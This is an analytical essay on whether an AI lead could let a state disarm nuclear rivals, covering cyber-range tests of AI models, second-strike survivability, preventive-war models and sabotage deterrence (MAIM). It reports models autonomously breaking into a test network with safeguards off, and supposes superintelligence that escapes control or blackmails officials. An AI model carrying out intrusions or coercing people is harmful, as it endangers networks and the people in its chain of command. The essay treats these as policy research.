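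The AI Security Institute had planted a weak route for models to find in an earlier range, The Last Ones. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which had no planted route and followed many standard defensive practices. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the institute published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in and completed the attack in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

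*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 per success, an attacker can afford to try thousands of times. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, something the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

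However, several features of the test made the attack easier. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, although a government using its own country's best model could presumably arrange that. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they started with roughly the access of an intruder who already had a foothold, but without any passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

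The simulation's lack of a security team matters most for a plan to stop rival states. Nobody could notice the intruder, disconnect a machine or restore a backup, and the models had no reason to avoid setting off alarms. A national AI programme that expects sabotage would have staff to do all three around the clock, probably with AI models only months behind the attacker's. It could also keep its most valuable systems off the internet. After breaking into a network, the attacker would still have to do lasting damage at every site before the defenders at one site could warn the others.

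Real products have also proved harder to attack than simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on attacks against actual software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but on none in the top category, "Elite". These rates are well above GPT-5.6 Sol's 14 to 17 per cent in the three lower categories, but they are still too low for a plan that needs every attack to work.

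The institute rightly calls its Zero Energy results a floor on what the models can do, because a model that beats a test at the first attempt hasn't shown its limits. Superintelligence would be far better than anything the institute has tested. Attackers may also have a structural advantage. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official quoted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. But as of September, software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates for months, and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. The NCSC did see a marked rise in attacks that autumn, but none of the weaknesses involved were new.

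The 2026 tests make it plausible that a leader could break into many of a rival's networks quickly and cheaply. They provide little evidence about whether the leader could find every project or prevent recovery, and none about the rival's nuclear weapons.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Winter-Levy on what AI means for nuclear deterrence. She told Rodriguez that a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying the rival's whole arsenal in a "splendid first strike", shooting down whatever the rival launched in reply, or disabling the command systems used to order a launch. She and Winter-Levy think AI probably won't make any of these methods reliable.

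Submarines are the hardest targets today because seawater hides them. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told The Washington Times (2025) that superintelligence might produce "transparent oceans", in which submarines could no longer hide. The idea is that AI would combine faint signals from a great many sensors to pick out a submarine from the noise.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues against this in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker would need to find and destroy several submarines at once, which requires thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as intended without a realistic rehearsal. Defenders could add decoys. If submarines did become easy to detect in the oceans, defenders could move them to large inland lakes, beyond the reach of anti-submarine forces. Fearon credits this suggestion to his colleague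 Andrew Lim.

Mobile missiles travel on trucks, and to destroy them an attacker has to know where each truck will be when its own weapons arrive. Satellites and AI that can search their images quickly make this easier. Fearon answers that a commander can choose where to send the trucks by tossing a coin in private. An AI can't predict the result, however intelligent it is, because it lacks the necessary information, so it would have to spot each truck after the truck moved.

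AI may also make hiding easier. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the view of RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI could act as a "fog of war machine" by improving military deception. In his 2023 book, Geist also argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be computationally intractable, so that no computer could do it well enough. That seems too strong, because intractability results usually rule out a perfect solution to every version of a problem. An attacker needs to solve only one version, and the solution need not be perfect, though it must be extremely good.

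### How many warheads would survive

If a rival has N warheads and an attacker destroys each one independently with probability p, the expected number of survivors is N(1 − p), and the chance that none survives is p^N. With 300 warheads and a p of 99 per cent, an average of three survive, and the chance that none survives is about 5 per cent.

Public estimates in 2025 put China's nuclear stockpile at about 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

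| Warheads | Chance of destroying each | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 600 | 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 37% |

An attacker with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each warhead would have only about a 55 per cent chance of destroying all 600. To raise that to 95 per cent, it would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 12,000. A rival can therefore become much harder to disarm by building more weapons. An attacker that could have disarmed China in 2020, when its arsenal was perhaps a third to a half of its present size, might be unable to do so now with the same technology.

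The warheads' fates are not independent, because warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. Suppose China's 600 warheads sat in 50 groups of 12, and the attacker destroyed each group with 99 per cent reliability. The expected number of survivors would still be six, but the chance that none survived would rise from 0.2 per cent to about 60 per cent. If the attack failed, however, at least 12 warheads would survive, rather than as few as one.

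Shared errors limit how likely a strike is to succeed. If one sensor network guides the whole strike and there is a 10 per cent chance that decoys have fooled it, the chance of complete success can't exceed 90 per cent, however accurate the missiles are. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligent AI could estimate the odds of an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test, so a president would have to trust the AI's estimate and risk losing several cities if it was wrong.

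The calculation leaves out factors that help each side. Analysts think that China keeps many of its warheads in storage in peacetime, so an attacker might not need to destroy all 600 at once. But the table assumes complete surprise. If China detected the attack and launched its missiles before the strike landed, the strike's reliability would hardly matter.

*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026) argues that an arsenal would still deter if only 5 per cent of it were left, which for China would be about 30 warheads. A leader who believed that losing to a rival meant the end of the country might accept more damage than this argument assumes, but few leaders have ever thought a technological lead worth losing a city.

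### Missile defence and command systems

A missile shield would allow the attacker's strike to be less reliable. If a strike destroyed each warhead with 99 per cent reliability and a shield stopped 90 per cent of those that survived, each warhead would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, the same as with a 99.9 per cent reliable strike and no shield. The shield would also face a few scattered missiles rather than hundreds at once. This is why rivals object to defences that could never stop a full attack.

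Today's defences against long-range missiles have a limited number of expensive interceptors. Pimpale thinks that a large AI lead could change this by making military hardware cheap enough to build in enormous quantities. Fearon considers a near-perfect defence even less likely than a perfect first strike, because attackers can use decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, and weapons that aren't delivered by missile. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

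The leader might instead attack command systems to stop a launch order from getting through, since AI has improved faster at hacking than at finding submarines. Fearon expects states to respond by separating these systems more strictly from other networks and using printed codes that hackers can't read remotely. He also points out that disabling communications would work only for a time. The leader would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival repaired its communications.

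Fearon admits that he has no answer if AI could quickly brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people in its chain of command. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in such a world. This is a gap in his case, but a smaller one than it seems. Ordinary persuasion and blackmail might work on some officers, but disarming the country would require compromising enough of them at the same time without anyone reporting it.

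A government that feared losing its command system could also arrange to retaliate without it. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system for this, known as the "dead hand", and Rendall and colleagues think that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. Horowitz (2026) similarly suggests that nuclear-armed states seem less likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they are confident in their second strike. A leading state that came close to being able to disarm a rival could therefore make an accidental nuclear war more likely without gaining the power to win one.

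### Whether rivals could adapt in time

Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time to put in place, and his critics think a superintelligence would leave no time for them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had finished an intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Washington would have been tempted to strike before Moscow could diversify its forces. The essay argues that technology actually advanced slowly enough for each side to protect its weapons, but that a state with automated military research might get decades or more ahead of its rivals.

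Fearon replies that somebody still has to turn designs into working weapons. Even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm requires factories, suppliers, trained crews and thousands of small decisions that people and organisations will disagree about. Automated factories would remove some of these delays, but they would take time to build, and a rival could watch the construction by satellite.

The attacker also has the harder task, because it must defeat the defender's forces at sea, on land and in the air, while the defender needs only one part of its arsenal to survive. The defender could deploy decoys, better protect its communications and move its launchers more often in a matter of months, whereas new submarines can take most of a decade. A rival that waited for proof of the danger might not have time to build submarines, but it could probably still deploy decoys.

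A seven-month lead is very unlikely to disarm China, and even less likely to disarm Russia, whose arsenal is much larger. A lead worth several decades of military technology might be enough, if the leader could also build the hardware before its rivals reacted. People who think this is probable rely mainly on estimates of how fast AI could transform manufacturing, and there is far less evidence about that than about hacking.

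Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the winner of the race won't rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If it doesn't survive, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, which will endanger everyone, whoever wins. Advocates of a decisive lead therefore need deterrence to fail, and need the leader to get through the dangerous period that follows before a frightened rival acts.

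### Slower routes to dominance

A state that failed both tests could still become much more powerful than its rivals. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) offers a framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence as AGI develops, which is a broader question than whether either could disarm the other. Without issuing an ultimatum, a country might use AI to grow faster, sell other countries the systems they depend on, and spend some of the proceeds on its armed forces.

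Compound growth makes this route powerful even when the yearly advantage is modest. If two economies start equal and one grows 15 per cent a year relative to the other, it will be about four times the other's size after ten years. IAPS expects a leader in AI to build an economic and industrial advantage before a military one.

Wealth alone wouldn't remove a nuclear deterrent. The American economy is already roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, and Fearon points out that this hasn't enabled the United States to depose the Kim regime or make it give up its weapons programme. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid more by accepting a higher risk of war. A richer leader could win more disputes over minor interests, but it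 would still have reason to back down when its rival's survival was at stake.

States without nuclear weapons cannot make such a bid. Fearon expects AI to make conventional forces more effective against them, and many would also depend on models and chips that the leader could withhold. A lead far too small to stop China's AI programme could still let the leader overrule most governments on matters they care about a great deal.

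## Would rivals attack before the lead became decisive?

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack while it still had one. It could strike the leader's data centres or chip supply and count on its own missiles to deter full-scale retaliation. Strategists call this a preventive attack, made because the attacker expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive attack tries to beat an enemy strike that seems only hours or days away.

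### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies commitment problems as one reason they sometimes fail. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise later. The other state may therefore prefer a war now to a much worse bargain in a few years. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops the idea and traces the danger to large, fast shifts in power.

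A model simpler than either of theirs is enough to show the logic. It has five symbols.

- V is the total value to the rival of what the two states are contesting, which is worth 1 in each period.
- δ is the discount factor, here 0.9. The rival values each period at 0.9 times the one before, so V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10.
- w is the rival's chance of winning a war now, here 50 per cent. The winner keeps everything.
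- c is what the war would cost the rival, in the same units.
- q is the chance that the lead becomes decisive in the next period if the rival waits.

Attacking now is worth wV − c, or 5 − c, to the rival. If the lead is certain to become decisive (q = 1), the most the leader can offer is everything at stake in the current period, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it has no reason to offer anything. Waiting is therefore worth 1, so the rival attacks if 5 − c is greater than 1, that is, if c is below 4.

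An attack leaves both sides worse off than a permanent, even split of the stakes, which would give each side 5 and avoid the losses of a war. The rival rejects the split because it can't make the leader honour it.

If q is only 20 per cent, there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival will be as strong next period as it is today, and it can then still get at least the value of a war, 5 − c. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × (5 − c), or 4.6 − 0.72c, so the rival attacks only if c is below about 1.4. If q is below about 11 per cent, it doesn't attack even when war costs nothing, because it can take today's offer and keep the option of fighting later.

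Slow shifts are less dangerous for a similar reason. If the rival's chance of winning a war fell from 50 to 45 per cent by the next period, a generous enough offer now would always make waiting more attractive than fighting. A lead that grew gradually would leave time for a series of such offers, but an intelligence explosion might not.

### What nuclear retaliation does to the cost

When the leader has nuclear weapons, most of the rival's cost of attacking, c, comes from the risk that the leader will use them. We can write this cost as c = d + rK, where d is the direct cost of the attack, r is the chance of nuclear retaliation, and K is the damage that retaliation would do. The table gives the highest r at which the rival would still attack if d is 0.5.

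| Damage from retaliation (K) | Decisive lead certain | Decisive lead 50% likely | Decisive lead 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (equal to everything at stake) | 35% | 27% | 9% |
| 50 | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 100 | 3.5% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern is informative. A missile strike on American soil would probably carry a higher risk than any figure in the bottom two rows, whereas a cyberattack that slowed a training run might not. A frightened rival would therefore be more likely to begin with sabotage. A government that thinks defeat would be as bad as nuclear war, as in the top row, is much harder to deter.

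A rival also needs a good enough chance of success. If an attack had only a 10 per cent chance of stopping the leader, a rival that was certain to lose the race would gain nothing by attacking, even if attacking had no downside. This applies less to sabotage, because a rival can attempt it repeatedly.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons for war. Advocates of racing assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, each government will see the other's project as a threat to its survival. A rival would have to attack before the American project was finished. It might limit itself to cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear weapons, in the hope that Washington wouldn't respond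 with a full nuclear strike.

They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its nuclear-armed rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then nobody would need to race them. The United States might conceal its progress, but its power use, construction, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, which requires a race so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

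China could also shrink the American lead by stealing the models. Preventing that theft would give China more reason to attack, and the security required would probably concentrate the project in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage.

This argument is strong against anyone who is sure the lead will be decisive, but much weaker against someone who thinks it merely possible. In the model above, cutting q from 100 to 20 per cent reduces the largest loss the rival would accept by almost two-thirds. War might also be avoided in a fourth way, if Beijing wanted to attack but concluded that an attack would fail or bring ruin. The United States could then race without being attacked, though the safety of its cities would depend on Beijing's caution.

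Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to race only if the other does. People more often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, both states get a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

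That result is encouraging, but it depends on how little a state gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma. An advocate of a decisive lead who sees little risk of losing control of the AI, or of being destroyed before it is ready, would probably put the value above 10. So the disagreement about which game the two states are playing is about the size of those risks.

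Even a government that accepts those risks might race out of distrust. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible once the model also includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misaligned AI.

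### How likely an attack is

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to attack. IAPS summarises their *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as predicting that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence, through cyberattacks or even physical strikes on data centres and power supplies. They want to turn this expectation into a system of deterrence, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

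Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They examined three scenarios for RAND, an American research organisation, and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The newsletter Import AI lists the variables in their framework: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by attacking, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable anyway. The first three correspond roughly to q, w and c in the model. The fourth concerns what the rival expects to lose if it waits, which the model set at everything.

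War is unlikely on this view because all four variables must favour attack, and between nuclear powers the expected damage alone usually rules it out. The historical record broadly supports this view. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, although China couldn't yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons.

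Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither superpower seems likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a similar gamble would be especially likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself explosively.

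An attack would also face practical obstacles. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for starting one. The leading country could exploit this by adding computing power gradually, so that no single step seemed worth fighting over.

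Oscar Delaney of IAPS estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would set American AI development back by at least six months at 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 42 per cent chance of a successful attack. Russia might have even more reason to attack, because it has little hope of catching up by itself.

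Much of the apparent conflict between 42 per cent and "low" arises because the estimates cover different events. Delaney includes cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, while Burdette and Demelash are mainly estimating the chance of war, so both could be right. A state that looks close to a decisive lead should probably expect sabotage attempts, but it has decent grounds to think a deliberate attack on its homeland would remain unlikely. The remaining danger is that sabotage escalates. AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so the victim may read more into an attack than the attacker intended.

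Burdette and Demelash also found that states seem more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A possible reason, based on the model, is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to strengthen its attack and weaken the enemy's retaliation. A state that only fears a rival's AGI has to act on a forecast and use older weapons. If this is right, the leader is more likely than the laggard to start a war, and the most dangerous moment may come after the leader has built AGI but before it has stopped others from building it.

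The American think tank CNAS recommends that policymakers rehearse a US intervention against a Chinese AGI project to work out when and how to intervene. Such planning is prudent, but a Chinese officer who read the recommendation would have a new reason to prepare an attack.

### Why belief is enough

In the model, q is the rival's estimate of the chance of a decisive lead, and that estimate may be wrong. If Beijing wrongly believed that even a seven-month lead could be enough to disarm China, it would feel the same pressure to attack as if the belief were true, and might start a war over a threat that didn't exist. The United States and its allies made a similar mistake in 2003, when they invaded Iraq largely because they thought it was hiding weapons of mass destruction, although Iraq had ended its programmes to build them years earlier.

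A mistaken belief can do harm even if it doesn't lead to a planned attack. Rendall and colleagues note that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. An officer who thinks an AI may have compromised the country's warning systems has less reason to wait for confirmation.

Public talk of dominance makes such beliefs more likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that American advocates of dominance, including Dario Amodei with his call for "robust military superiority", have given China and Russia clear reason to worry. People who only want governments to take AI seriously face a similar problem because, as Import AI observes, explaining to leaders how powerful AI could become might persuade them to attack. But leaders who don't believe AI could become that powerful have little reason to guard against a system that nobody can control.

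For now, uncertainty probably helps keep the peace. Patell and Guest think that rivals who are unsure whether the lead will be decisive, or how the winner would use it, may not be afraid enough to attack. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. That scepticism could vanish quickly if AI began to improve itself. An extremely fast takeoff might be over before Beijing could react, and a slow one might never produce a decisive lead. A takeoff lasting months or a few years would give China a reason to attack and the time to do it.

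However, uncertainty about AI's effects isn't reassuring in itself. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers the possibility that AI is equally likely to raise the annual risk of nuclear war tenfold or cut it tenfold. The expected risk would then be about five times today's.

### What crisis games have found

Nobody can observe a real race to superintelligence, so some researchers have run games that simulate one. In Intelligence Rising, a board game that Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University helped create, four teams typically play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

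Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games over four years. Katzke and Futerman cite their finding that states which fall behind regularly turn to direct military conflict. Without a treaty protecting their autonomy, those states "will likely feel justified in launching such attacks", because they see the leader's AI as a threat to their existence. This closely fits the commitment problem, but it is weak evidence of how likely real states are to attack. The players had chosen a game about transformative AI, so they accepted its premise while they played, and they faced no real losses if they attacked.

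*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which explored the choice from the American side. Participants advised the president in a discussion guided by someone playing the National Security Advisor. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

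Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive responses, which would have required cutting short normal government procedures. They also gave more weight to options that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. All participants wanted better ways to verify claims about AGI.

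Two Moonshots doesn't show whether China would attack, since its participants were advising Washington. It does suggest that believing in a decisive lead would push American officials towards riskier choices. The evidence for that belief was a company's announcement and an intelligence report.

### Warning signs, and Taiwan

Dispersal of data centres would be one sign of rising danger, especially if a state began moving its most advanced projects underground or splitting them among many hidden sites. Making data centres harder to destroy reduces the gain from attacking them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient for the sake of stability, rather than concentrate on winning. But construction takes years and satellites can watch it, so a rival already considering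 an attack would have a reason to strike before the new sites were ready. The risk therefore depends a good deal on whether a state protects its data centres early, during a calm period, or in the middle of a crisis.

Sudden secrecy is another sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Rivals might draw a similar inference today if a leading AI laboratory stopped releasing models and publishing results, although the laboratory could equally be protecting trade secrets.

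An ultimatum would be much less ambiguous, because a rival told to close its AI projects would learn that the leader thinks its advantage is nearly decisive and means to use it. In the model, this moves q close to 100 per cent. If the demand comes with a deadline, the rival also learns how long it has left to attack.

A rival's attack may be most likely to begin with a confrontation over Taiwan. China could cut the leader's supply of new chips by blockading the island, and it might expect a lower risk of nuclear retaliation because it wouldn't be striking American territory. American export controls give China less to lose from a blockade, since it can't buy the chips whose production it would interrupt. But American companies would keep the chips they already had, so a blockade would take effect slowly and make little sense against a project only months from completion.

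Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes how China, cornered by American technology controls, might look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. A war there could also start for reasons unrelated to AI. Once it had started, China would already be suffering many of the consequences that normally deter it, and Delaney thinks attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would then seem less outlandish.

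Other countries might be attacked before the United States is. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A rival that wanted to slow an American project without attacking American soil could also strike data centres abroad. Host governments have little say over whether the work done there makes those data centres a target.

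## Would sabotage threats or agreed limits be safer?

The great powers could try to end the race without anybody winning it, either by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence or by agreeing on limits and checking that everyone keeps to them. Either way, several states would keep advanced AI, and no nuclear-armed state would have to accept permanent defeat. That would remove the strongest motive for a preventive attack, if the threats or limits worked.

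### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the case for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025. Like the advocates of a decisive lead, they think superintelligence could make one state dominant, but they add that the state might lose control of it. Either outcome would endanger rival states, which gives them reason to disable a project to build it before it is finished. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from starting such a project.

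MAIM's name echoes mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter attacks by threatening terrible punishment afterwards. But MAIM deters a bid for dominance mainly by making it likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore think that critics who look for a guarantee of retaliation are applying the wrong test. The threat can work even if the victim can't identify the saboteur, because few governments want to pay for a project that someone will probably wreck.

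Sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A worried state would start with covert interference, move to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and, as a last resort, threaten things unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to stop. To keep the steps small, states would tell each other which projects they couldn't tolerate, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections. They would also avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that made them look like they were preparing to seek dominance.

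MAIM needs governments to leave some critical AI assets exposed to their most capable enemies, which is a lot to ask. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. Their top priority was a national policy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

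MAIM can keep the peace only if rivals see dangerous progress in time, recognise when they should act, and attack with enough force to do sufficient damage without starting a war. Critics have challenged each of these conditions.

### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, data centres and computing power are unreliable guides to progress. DeepSeek needed much less hardware than its American competitors to develop its R1 model, whose release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Part of that efficiency came from better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect.

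Arnold fears that American analysts could overestimate or underestimate China's progress. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and trigger an attack. Or they might miss a real breakthrough made with ordinary-looking hardware. At least a dozen American laboratories build frontier models, many of them at several sites, and each government would try to deceive the other about its progress. A spy with enough access to report on a model may also be able to steal it.

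Even rare errors add up under constant monitoring. Suppose a government reviews its rival's programme every month, with a 2 per cent chance each time of wrongly concluding that a bid for dominance is under way. After five years without any such bid, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent. The first response under MAIM would probably be small, but it would still be an attack on a country that had done nothing unusual.

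Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Frightened governments would consider attacking anyway, and inspections would at least give them better information. They are right about the danger, but MAIM could still make an attack more likely, because a government that has promised to sabotage threatening projects will have plans and access ready and will look weak if it sees a warning and does nothing.

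### Where to draw the line

Even with perfect information, a government would still have to decide when to act. The best-known red line that MAIM's proponents offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tested this idea against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the line itself. The target mustn't be able to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, the deterrer must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is.

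Abecassis thinks a ban on recursion does badly on all three. By the time thousands of AIs are doing research on their own, little time may remain. AI companies also hand research over to their models gradually, so it would again be unclear when a company had crossed the line. A model that is good at ordinary programming is usually good at programming AI as well, so a line strict enough to catch every dangerous model would also catch many commercial ones.

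He also finds the argument circular. MAIM's proponents want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the threat is believable only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs inspections to do that. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something easier to find, such as data centres that serve ordinary customers, but that would be blackmail on a scale that rivals have strong reason to resist.

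Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. However, both sides would recognise a national blackout, and no company profits from coming close to causing one. AI companies profit from almost every step towards automated research, so their governments would be under constant pressure to test how much the rival would tolerate.

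### Whether the attacks would stay limited

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would stop a determined state, because it would lose its project whether it stopped or its rivals destroyed it, and so would lose little by continuing. The reply is that the state would lose more than this by continuing. It would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and ignoring repeated warnings would give its rivals grounds for stronger measures.

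This reply implies that if losing the project isn't enough to deter, the real deterrent is the prospect of a wider conflict. As Abecassis observes, MAIM then becomes deterrence by punishment, which is usually less stable than deterrence by denial.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes a RAND prediction that the result will be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on both sides being able to get away with striking first, while peace between the nuclear powers depended on neither being able to.

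A state might also deter the sabotage itself. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance is a smaller risk than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that view by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

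Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for total dominance as the real act of aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect other governments to come to accept this view, and point out that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but an attacker can't count on its victim accepting this view by the day of the attack.

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. Washington and Beijing would each formally promise not to attack the other's AI, keep close watch on its progress, stay roughly level with it, and make their own data centres and infrastructure hard to cripple. This would probably make a crisis less dangerous, but it relies on superintelligence arriving through many small steps and does little to stop either country from building a system it can't control.

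Oscar Delaney's review for IAPS estimates a 42 per cent chance that China could effectively sabotage American projects and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that both would happen. That looks too low for a government to rely on MAIM, but still far too high for a state planning a decisive lead to ignore.

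### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Nobody has openly sabotaged a superintelligence project, but governments have been attacking each other's nuclear programmes since 1942. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks up to 2007. Peacetime attacks only modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks achieved less, often because the attacker missed or didn't know where the important sites were. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear research and set back production by a few months.

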